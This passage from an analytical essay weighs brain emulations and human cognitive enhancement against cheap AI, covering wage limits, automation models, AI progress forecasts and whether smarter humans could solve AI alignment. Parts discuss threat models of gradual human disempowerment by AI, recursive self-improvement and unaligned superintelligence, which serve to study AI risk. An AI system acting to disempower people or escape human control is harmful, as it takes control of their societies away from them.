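Finally, Hanson expects property, contracts and trade to achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its costs. Hanson points out that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough, without needing to be devoted to a superorganism.

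Hanson's objections are strong against the idea that superorganisms would grow until one ran the world. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would share values and so cooperate somewhat better. His objections are less reassuring about values, because his alternative also favours people who will agree to a short life on hard terms. He admits there would be some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, though probably much less than a superorganism would need. A copy that had signed the contract might also change its mind when the money ran out, which Shulman's loyal copies would be less likely to do.

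### Whether different values are worse values

Another reply is that digital minds would have different values, but that this would not be a disaster. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson compares people who are appalled by a future of emulations to parents who want to disown a child. Foragers looked down on how farmers lived, and farmers looked down on industrial people. Each group might have disowned its descendants, but most of us would advise them to look closely at those descendants' lives first. Hanson says he can't confidently call someone wrong if they study the emulations' world in detail and still reject it.

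The comparison depends on whether earlier people would have approved of what came later. Commenters on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* disagreed about this. One held that people usually endorse the way their values change. Another thought this was mostly an illusion, because people judge a past change by the values it left them with. That bias is real, but his estimate of its size is a guess: he thought only about 10% of the apparent approval would remain if we could ask people before their values changed.

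Values could also change much faster among uploads than they have in history, because uploads could think much faster. The changes could go further too. Human values have so far varied within limits, because every generation starts with newborn brains much like those of the one before, so some traits reappear whatever the parents believed. Sotala lists jokes, music, gossip, mourning and hospitality among the things found in cultures all over the world. The move from farm to factory changed people's daily lives and moral views, but people still wanted friends. Uploads that could edit their drives, or copy adults who lacked them, would no longer have the common starting point that newborn brains provide.

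### Art, play and the human-sized mind

Play and art might survive if they turned out to be useful. One theory explains much apparently wasteful behaviour as a display of qualities that are hard to observe directly. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so it gives peahens reliable evidence of his health. Jokes, poems and dancing may likewise show off qualities such as intelligence or energy. If uploads had to impress each other, they might keep these habits.

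Bostrom considers this possible but gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank considering a loan already relies more on financial records than on an expensive watch, and an auditing firm could inspect an upload's mind directly. Third, some displays aren't worth saving. Among the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at ceremonies. Future displays might be just as wasteful and give nobody any pleasure.

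The first doubt is weaker than the other two, because people also try to impress allies, customers and rivals. Bostrom mentions the Moon landings as a contest for prestige between nations. But displays survive competition only while they are the best way to convince someone, and direct inspection would make them less necessary for all these purposes.

A last possibility is that whole minds of roughly human scope would remain efficient. Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, and that both might need an executive module fitted to them. He points to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 why companies exist. Buying every small task on the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms, so a company does some of the work itself. Similarly, an upload should use an outside module only when this saves more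 effort than it takes to explain the problem. A long multiplication takes seconds to explain, but explaining everything one knows about a friend to find out whether a joke would hurt her could take longer than working it out oneself.

Bostrom sees no compelling reason to rely on this. Human minds may be efficient only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains. Recent AI gives his critics some support, since one large network trained on many subjects often does better than a collection of specialised programs. But these networks use outside tools for arithmetic and searches, and their design has little in common with a brain's.

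Even if minds of human scope proved efficient, that would protect their general structure better than their values. An upload could keep its language, memory and judgement together in one mind and still lose its taste for music, which would leave it more time for paid work.

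## Enhanced workers in an economy with cheap AI

An upload that gave up music for paid work, or a person with a milder cognitive enhancement, would still need an employer willing to pay for the extra hours. How much an employer will pay depends on the cost of having a machine do the same work, and that cost has been falling fast.

### How cheap AI limits pay

Suppose an AI system can do a task for *c* dollars, counting everything the employer spends to get a usable result, and a person can do *q* such tasks an hour. An employer who can buy either has no reason to pay the person more than

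wage limit = *q* × *c*

If AI checks an invoice for 50 cents and a clerk checks 60 an hour, the clerk's limit is $30 an hour. An enhancement that multiplies the clerk's output by *k* also multiplies the limit by *k*, so a clerk who learned to check 120 invoices an hour could earn up to $60. Now let the price of the AI's work fall by a factor *g* each year (unrelated to the *g* of intelligence tests). The limit returns to where it started after

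years until the gain is gone = ln *k* / ln *g*

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, this cost fell 5–10-fold a year. At the slower rate, falling AI costs would offset a doubling of the clerk's output in about five months (ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years). At the faster rate, they would do so in less than four months.

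After that, the enhanced clerk can still earn twice as much as an ordinary one, but the amount each can earn keeps shrinking. If both always earn the limit and work 2,000 hours a year, the enhancement adds between $26,000 and $37,000 over a career. If AI's price never fell, the enhancement would add $60,000 every year.

Pay can be well below the limit because clerks compete with each other. If every clerk doubled their output and companies had the same number of invoices to check, employers would need only half as many hours of work.

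### How fast the price is falling

The 5–10-fold figure averages very different rates. On the science test, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the most capable models available became 3–18 times more expensive each year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. Work that only the latest models can do may therefore be expensive at first.

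Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost fell by an average of 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new and 32% a quarter two years later. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an extreme case from the same study. Scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

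These are the prices of reaching a given test score, and a high score is not the same as useful work. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and Pplware notes that real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a different measure, list prices per token adjusted for capability, and found a much slower fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). All of that fall came in 2025.

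Part of the difference is that Zhu's index describes the whole market, while the other two studies followed the best value at each level. A wage limit depends on the cheapest AI that does the job well enough, so the figures from those two studies are more relevant here. But the price of a job depends on how many tokens it takes as well as the price per token, and newer models often use more tokens. Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but withdrew an early result and concluded that the data could not show whether that price had risen or fallen. The main obstacle was that the company supplying the data had counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026.

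The table shows how long a one-time gain in output would last at each rate, treating Zhu's price per token as a price per task. The first row corresponds to the earlier example of an implant that made typing instantaneous for someone who types for a fifth of the day.

| Output multiplied by | Price falls 1.7-fold a year (Zhu) | 5-fold | 10-fold | 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 months | 1.7 months | 1.2 months | 1 month |
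| 2 | 16 months | 5 months | 3.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 17 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 13.5 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 2.7 years |

No enhancement demonstrated in healthy people comes close to the second row. If the price per task were not falling, the gain would last indefinitely, but that seems unlikely for work that AI already does well.

### Where the limit does not apply

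The limit applies only to work that AI can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six models, including the two that led its index of general capability, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Such tasks have no *c* yet to compare with a wage, although AI may do parts of them.

Employment figures also suggest that the limit does not yet constrain most workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found that chatbots had not changed pay or hours, and they ruled out average effects above 1%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed executives in four rich countries, and more than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years.

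Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Higher interest rates hit some of these occupations at about the same time, though the comparison controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm. All of these studies cover a period when AI was weaker than it is now, so they provide little evidence about the next few years.

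An enhancement would be worth more if it let someone do work that AI cannot do than if it made them faster at work that AI can do. Raising IQ may be a poor way to achieve this. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground takes far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet, yet most people do it without effort and would do it no better with another 15 IQ points.

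### Comparative advantage, horses and emulations

Economists often answer fears of mass displacement with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one cannot do everything at once.

Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 research reports or 1,000 translated letters, while an hour of human work can produce one report or 100 translated letters. For every ten letters the AI translates, it writes one fewer report. A person who translates 100 letters therefore frees enough computing time for the AI to write ten more reports. If a report sells for $5, that person's hour is worth up to $50, ten times what they could earn by writing reports themselves.

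But the $50 is the wage limit again, since an AI translation costs 50 cents at these prices and the person does 100 an hour. Comparative advantage explains why the limit is above zero, but it doesn't stop the limit from falling. If computing became so plentiful that a report sold for 5 cents, the same hour of translation would be worth 50 cents.

Enhancement can turn out only to delay the replacement of workers, just as a breed of horse twice as strong would have lasted only a little longer against engines. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways arrived, because horses still hauled goods to and from the stations. Engines then took over short journeys and ploughing too, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses were left. Clark remarks that all the horses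 could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that this wage would not have paid for their feed.

Unlike horses, people can retrain, own property and vote. Retraining helps only while there is other work that pays enough. Property and votes protect people by giving them something to live on besides wages.

Hanson's emulations would push pay down even further. In the earlier example, a copy of a trained lawyer cost $501 a year, or about 17 cents an hour if it works eight hours a day. An ordinary human lawyer who worked at the same speed could charge no more than that. Hanson accepts this and expects humans in such a world to live on investments, pensions or charity.

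The emulated lawyer's wage would also have a limit. Hanson's wage formula assumes that nothing cheaper can do the work. If a language model, which seems to need far less computation, could do the lawyer's job, the emulation would earn less than its hardware cost, just as the horses earned less than their upkeep.

### When computing power can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyses an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all useful work given enough computing power. The computation needed for each kind of work falls as methods improve but eventually levels off, while the supply of computing power keeps growing.

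Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. He shows that Ricardo's principle would not reserve any bottleneck work for humans. If AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the rest, the AI half would keep growing while the human half stayed the same size, and the whole economy could grow no faster than the human half. It would then be profitable to use computing power for the human tasks as well.

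People can still find work in this economy, but their wages can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages level off instead of falling to zero because the amount of computation per task stops falling. Someone who doubled their output would permanently double their pay, so the prospects for enhanced workers are better in Restrepo's long run than under today's price trends.

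Enhancement does not preserve people's share of the economy. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second. If replacing one person took 10¹⁶ operations per second, a low estimate for a human brain, eight billion people would be equal to 8 × 10²⁵, which is still almost all of the combined capacity of people and computers. With a million times more computing power, people's share would fall to about 7%, and with a billion times more, to 0.008%. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, doubling everyone's output would delay the decline by less than nine months.

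Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more in total than before AGI. If they did not, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. This argument holds only if skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone that also needs land and energy would have to compete with AI companies for them, much as growing feed for horses had to compete with other uses of the land. Restrepo expects the harm to be limited because AGI would help produce more energy and make better use of land. Korinek and Suh are less hopeful. They find that a fixed supply of an essential material can lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages.

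### Tasks that depend on each other

A more common reason for optimism is that jobs consist of many tasks, and automating some of them makes the others more valuable. This is why railways at first increased the demand for horses. Korinek and Suh's model shows how long the effect can last.

Suppose a product sells for $600 and requires one unit of work on each of ten tasks. There are 100 workers and 400 machines. Each can do one unit of work a day, but machines can do only the automated tasks. If seven tasks are automated, the workers do the other three. They can make about 33 products a day this way, and some machines stand idle. Because workers are the scarce input, they collect all of the income, or $200 a day each.

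When nine tasks are automated, there are more workers than the last task needs. Some of them have to go back to tasks that machines can do, where a worker is worth no more than a machine, which lowers everyone else's pay. The 500 workers and machines together make 50 products and earn $60 each. Wages have fallen by 70%, even though one task in ten still requires a person. If owners then increase the number of machines to 1,600, workers become scarce again and their pay recovers. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

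The race ends when all ten tasks are automated. A worker then earns $60 however many machines there are, the same as they would earn with no machines. This largely explains why Restrepo finds that wages rise while Korinek and Suh find that they collapse. Restrepo starts from an economy whose only input is human skill, whereas today's workers already earn more because they work with machines that cannot replace them.

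Whether automation eventually overtakes human workers depends on how complex human work can get. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex to automate. If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, as the finite size of the brain suggests, automation eventually passes it. In simulations where this takes five or 20 years, the economy grows about ten times as fast as usual, and wages collapse before automation reaches the limit. If some workers can do more complex tasks than others, a shrinking group of top workers earns more and more while most people's pay falls.

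Enhancing every worker can raise output and lower pay at the same time. If each worker's output doubles in the case with seven automated tasks, workers can do 67 units of each remaining task, but the machines can do only 57 units of theirs, so workers are no longer the scarce input. Output rises by 80%, to 60 products a day. The income is now spread over 600 units of capacity at $60 each, so an enhanced worker who supplies two units earns $120 instead of $200. The numbers are extreme because the example allows no substitution between tasks, and owners would soon add machines.

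### Human company and responsibility

Some customers want a person, however good the machine is. Millions of people follow chess between humans, although a program on a phone can play better than any human player. Law and custom also require a person to take responsibility for some decisions, such as sentencing a criminal.

Restrepo doubts that this will protect much essential work. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and matches the best human therapists, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. His argument is convincing where people want a result, such as a cure for a sick child, but less so where the person is part of what the customer wants, because a machine can't become an old friend by having more computing power. Even so, in his model the pay for such work stays below the cost of replacing it.

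Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for humans, such as that of priests and judges. They find that if enough of these jobs exist, labour stays scarce and wages keep rising even when machines could do everything. It is unclear how many there would be. Human work may remain but become much less common, as happened with horses. Americans still keep several million, mostly for riding and company, but far fewer than when horses were used for work. Legal protection for these jobs could also erode. If an insurer were willing to cover an AI's mistakes, a hospital might see little reason to pay a doctor to sign off on its work.

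Enhancement would add little to jobs of this kind, and might make people less suited to them. Chess federations punish players who get help from a computer, and an audience that wants to see ordinary human effort may lose interest in a player with an implant. Emulations are a harder case, because a customer who accepted one as human could have its company for the price of its hardware.

### Losing wages without losing income

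Workers' incomes can rise even as their wages fall, if they own some of the machines. In the ten-task example, the owners of machines earn nothing at first and $24,000 a day after everyone is enhanced. If the workers owned the machines in equal shares, each would receive $240 a day from them on top of $120 in wages, and would be much better off than before. In Restrepo's model, too, society keeps getting richer while almost all income goes to the owners of computing power.

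Most people own little capital. According to the Federal Reserve, the poorer half of American households hold about 2.5% of household wealth. Someone who lives on wages and loses them gains nothing from a boom in data centres, unless the government taxes the owners and shares out the money. Restrepo mentions a universal income and the possibility of treating computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, whose returns belong to everyone.

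Shares are therefore a serious alternative to enhancement for someone worried about AI. Doubling the clerk's output was worth at most $37,000 at the measured rates, and only if the clerk kept working. Shares in companies that profit from AI could grow with the economy and would pay even an owner who had stopped working. They could also lose their value if investors have already overpaid for them, and people without savings can afford neither shares nor enhancement.

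### Losing influence without losing property

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even if people can live well on their property after wages fall, they could still lose control of their societies, without any AI system planning it. They think companies and governments have served people's interests fairly well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers have had a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. If AI meets those needs, people will keep their formal rights, but companies and governments will have much less reason to respect those rights.

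Competition would drive the change, since a company that waits for human approval of each decision loses business to faster rivals. Managers who see the danger still have no safe way to hold out alone. Companies enriched by AI could then spend money persuading governments and the public to allow more of it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less to fear from its citizens, who could no longer halt the economy by striking.

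The milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, resembles Bostrom's relative displacement. Consumer spending is around 70% of the American economy. If people's spending tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to about 2%. They would be three times as rich, but businesses would plan power grids, ports and research mainly for other customers. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. As with the two kinds of displacement, much depends on whether the supply of these resources grows.

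The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied on LessWrong that he doubted this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended. People with loyal, capable AI advisers could find out they were losing influence and act to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think loyal AI would not be enough, because a company with a loyal AI would still have to keep up with its competitors.

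Greenblatt's reply is stronger for major shareholders than for workers who own no shares. A major shareholder whose AI managers follow instructions still controls the company. A worker without shares has depended on being able to withhold work, and a loyal AI adviser cannot make that threat effective again once cheap AI can do the work.

Another criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress while people are losing their influence. This is a real gap, because voters and governments would still have most of their power in the early stages, and a public that had lost its wages would have a strong motive to tax AI or slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by describing how wealth can buy political influence, but they cannot show that it would do so before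 voters reacted.

Enhancement would protect people's influence only as far as companies and states needed the enhanced people. A few indispensable experts could bargain very well for themselves, but they might not bargain for anyone else.

### Whether competition would force people to enhance themselves

Even an enhancement that did little to help people compete with AI could give them an advantage over each other. In the ten-task example with seven tasks automated, everyone starts at $200 a day. If only one worker doubles their output, that worker earns about $400. If all but one do, the one who doesn't earns $60 and the rest earn $120. Each worker therefore earns more by enhancing, whatever the others do, but if they all enhance, they all end up poorer than before, even without counting any side effects.

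People already expect this kind of pressure. In a 2008 *Nature* poll of 1,400 readers, most thought healthy children should not take drugs to improve concentration, but a third said they would feel pressure to give such drugs to their own children if others at school were taking them. Readers who chose to answer the poll may not be typical.

Employers can also pressure workers to use enhancements without formally requiring it. In the early 2000s, the US Air Force offered pilots dextroamphetamine for long missions and had them sign a form stating that taking it was voluntary. The same form said that a commander could declare a pilot who refused it unfit to fly the mission.

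Cheap AI could either increase or reduce the pressure on workers to seek enhancement. While only some work is automated, more people compete for what remains, and the pay gap between those who get it and those who do not may grow. Workers would then have more reason to accept the risks of enhancement, particularly if it could lift them into Korinek and Suh's shrinking group of stars. Once AI can do the remaining work cheaply, the reward for enhancement lasts only months, so few people would have surgery for it. Employers would also usually find it easier to give staff better software than to enhance them.

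Governments can forbid employers from requiring an enhancement. In 2006, Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, and several other American states have passed similar laws. But workers under such laws may still have to compete with colleagues who volunteer for an enhancement. Sports bodies go further and ban performance-enhancing drugs, which works only because they can test athletes and every competitor has to follow the same rules. A country that banned a useful enhancement at work could not impose the ban on foreign companies, and would have to decide whether to buy their products.

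## Whether enhancement could come in time, and what it could be for

A country deciding whether to allow an enhancement would also want to know when it would start to matter. Debiasing takes hours and a pill works the same day, but their effects are small. Genetic methods might eventually do more, but they would take decades. If parents choose among embryos in 2027, their child will have an expected advantage of a few IQ points and will reach 22, about the age when a gifted student begins original research, around 2050. The far larger gains that Benson-Tilsen hopes for depend on laboratory methods that don't yet work in humans. If biologists had them ready by 2037, the first children born using them would start research around 2060.

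Editing the genes of adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and so would brain emulation. Neither exists, and Schons's guess of the late 2040s for a human emulation could be wrong by decades.

### How fast AI is improving

AI companies release new models every few months. The best-known measure of their progress comes from METR, the research group that timed programmers with and without AI tools. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this pattern, which one can write as

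chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon will complete 3-hour tasks 80% of the time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when horizons would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours) at that rate and at slower ones.

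| Horizon doubles every | Reaches a working month in | Reaches a working year in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2027 | 2028 |
| 8 months | 2028 | 2031 |
| 12 months | 2029 | 2033 |
| 39 months | 2038 | 2050 |

At every rate in the table except the one in the last row, AI would reach year-long tasks before the child selected in 2027 reached a laboratory. That last rate is almost ten times slower than recent progress.

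The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had little left to test it on. But a 13-fold range is less than four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate, which is small compared with a wait of more than twenty years.

An error in the growth rate would matter much more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it does not weaken the figures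 from after the best models passed 30 minutes, around the end of 2024.

The tasks are a bigger problem. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own list of how the tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer can score every answer, none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That is too strong, because AI has also improved at real work.

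OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of the company's research tasks that AI agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It puts the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still considers people central to its research.

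In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that projections from METR's horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. If real horizons were 32 times shorter than projected but grew at the same rate, AI would be only five doublings, or 20 months, behind. Naam's more important claim is that real horizons are growing more slowly. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time increased much less than projected. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a long-term rate, but enhancement would need a lasting slowdown of this kind.

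METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benson-Tilsen wants enhanced people to solve philosophical problems, so this weakness is encouraging for him, provided it lasts for decades.

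AI may also be speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, which found that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

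Outsiders cannot check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. The finding also concerns scores on well-specified tests, where AI does best.

### What the forecasts leave room for

Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up so quickly that enhanced children would not have time to grow up. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Their dates have moved a good deal since then. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that their December 2025 model put an automated coder (AI that can develop software almost without help) at May 2031 and AI far beyond human intelligence at July 2034. Two months later, they judged that AI was progressing at about two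 thirds of the pace in their scenario and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By November 2026, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had returned to his original date and wrote that the intelligence explosion would be "happening in 2027 after all".

These forecasts have moved by several years within a year, so they deserve little confidence. But even on the latest of these dates, July 2034, the child selected in 2027 would be about six years old.

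*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests there is much more time. It reports a median estimate of 80% for the chance that most of its expert panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If AGI did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the survey implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. On that rough calculation, the selected child would probably finish training before AGI arrived, though with little time to spare if the median date was right.

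Both forecasts could turn out to be right because they are about different things. AI Futures' automated coder has to be good at programming, while the institute's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, teaching and management. An AI could automate most programming in 2031 and still fall short of the institute's definition in 2049.

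Which forecast matters more depends on what the enhancement is for. A lawyer who hopes to stay employable should care about when AI gets good at law. The earlier date matters more to a researcher who hopes to make AI safe, because AI that excels only at AI research might soon produce AI that excels at everything else. The institute carried out its survey in April and May 2026, before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

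### Smarter people and the alignment problem

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" when asked whether enhanced humans could keep pace with AI. They grant that a cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as a racing car, but argue that nobody could have built one by 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, even with a head start of up to twenty years. They also see a danger in trying to connect minds to machines, because if neuroscientists began to discover how the brain stores knowledge, AI developers might use the unfinished discovery first.

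The two still want more research on human enhancement, to help solve the alignment problem rather than to compete with AI. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that smarter people might solve this problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. They think a solution exists, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real one from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold.

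Many AI researchers hope to have AI do the work instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would already be dangerous. Its developers also could not train it specifically for alignment, because nobody knows what a correct answer looks like and so could not grade its attempts. A smarter human would avoid much of this difficulty because they would start with ordinary human feelings. They would also need only enough intelligence to design a safe AI, and would not have to stay sane while becoming millions of times more powerful.

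The argument assumes that greater intelligence brings better self-criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann to notice when they are rationalising, and to stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't. Their example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he worked out by careful thought from very little evidence.

History gives only partial support. Einstein also spent most of his last thirty years on an unsuccessful unified theory of physics, and Isaac Newton devoted years to alchemy. The psychologists who trained national risk analysts noted that people's blindness to their own biases doesn't correlate with intelligence. That evidence comes from the ordinary range of intelligence, and people far above it might be different. But selecting embryos for high scores on reasoning tests might not select for self-criticism,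 for which nobody has a genetic score.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think this could work while AI development continues, because a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem and would have no chance of winning a race against companies building unaligned AI. They would therefore first shut down frontier AI development everywhere. They present enhancement as the most promising of several things to invest in afterwards, and say people who reject it can still support the shutdown.

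The shutdown would have to last 47 years if biologists took ten years to develop a strong genetic method, the children enhanced with it took 22 years to grow up, and they then needed 15 years to solve alignment. A method that worked in adults would cut this to 25 years. These durations are only illustrative, but even with much more optimistic ones, several successive governments in every country with advanced AI would have to keep to the agreement.

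### Whether smarter people would speed up AI

Some enhanced people would presumably work for AI companies. Suppose that at the present pace developers are 10 years from building a dangerous superintelligence and alignment researchers are 40 years from knowing how to make it safe. If enhancement doubles everyone's output, those times fall to 5 and 20 years, and the solution still comes too late. For the solution to come first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than four times as much as it sped up AI development. Shutting down AI development would let the solution come first, because enhancement would then speed up only alignment research.

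Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk from AI. One of his reasons is that good results are harder to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. AI developers can also build a system, see where it falls short and try again. People trying to make superintelligence safe may get only one attempt, so they have to rely more on theory, which very intelligent people are best at.

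This is a plausible reason for alignment to benefit more, but nothing shows that it would benefit four times as much. The reason is also weaker if alignment researchers can learn a lot from experiments on AI systems that are not yet dangerous, as many are trying to do.

Benson-Tilsen also uses a version of the reversal test, an argument Bostrom helped develop. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were exactly the safest. More intelligence should therefore probably reduce the risk, though he does not claim this is a proof. Someone who worries about enhancement would reject the first step, because a world with fewer brilliant computer scientists might well have taken longer to build dangerous AI.

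His other reasons concern people's motives for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AI. If nearly all of the most capable people alive warned against building superintelligence, AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorant. A smarter head of an AI company might also see the danger and stop development.

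Competition weakens all three. Companies would still have a reason to build AI, because the geniuses would want salaries while the price of AI work keeps falling. Leaders of AI companies can also understand a danger and carry on, and making them more intelligent would not remove their rivals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has publicly called for slower AI development, and his company's research accelerated in the same months.

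### Values, access and help from AI

Enhanced people would not necessarily be good, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would have the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, which makes them a much better starting point than an AI built by training. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group in charge of creating superintelligence might try to seize power. As safeguards, they propose choosing people who are visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

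These safeguards suit adults better than embryos. Nobody can observe whether an embryo is altruistic, and selecting for test results does little or nothing to select for kindness. The children would also have their own ambitions. If 10,000 families used a strong genetic method and 1% of the children chose to work on alignment, that would add 100 researchers. Raising children for the task might produce more, but it would treat them as tools for a purpose they never agreed to, and some would surely refuse.

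Benson-Tilsen answers the objection about values by arguing that good values and wise judgement depend partly on understanding, which intelligence improves. This is true of some moral mistakes, since a person who does not realise that an action will cause harm may avoid it once they do, but greater understanding does not help with somebody who already knows about the harm and doesn't care.

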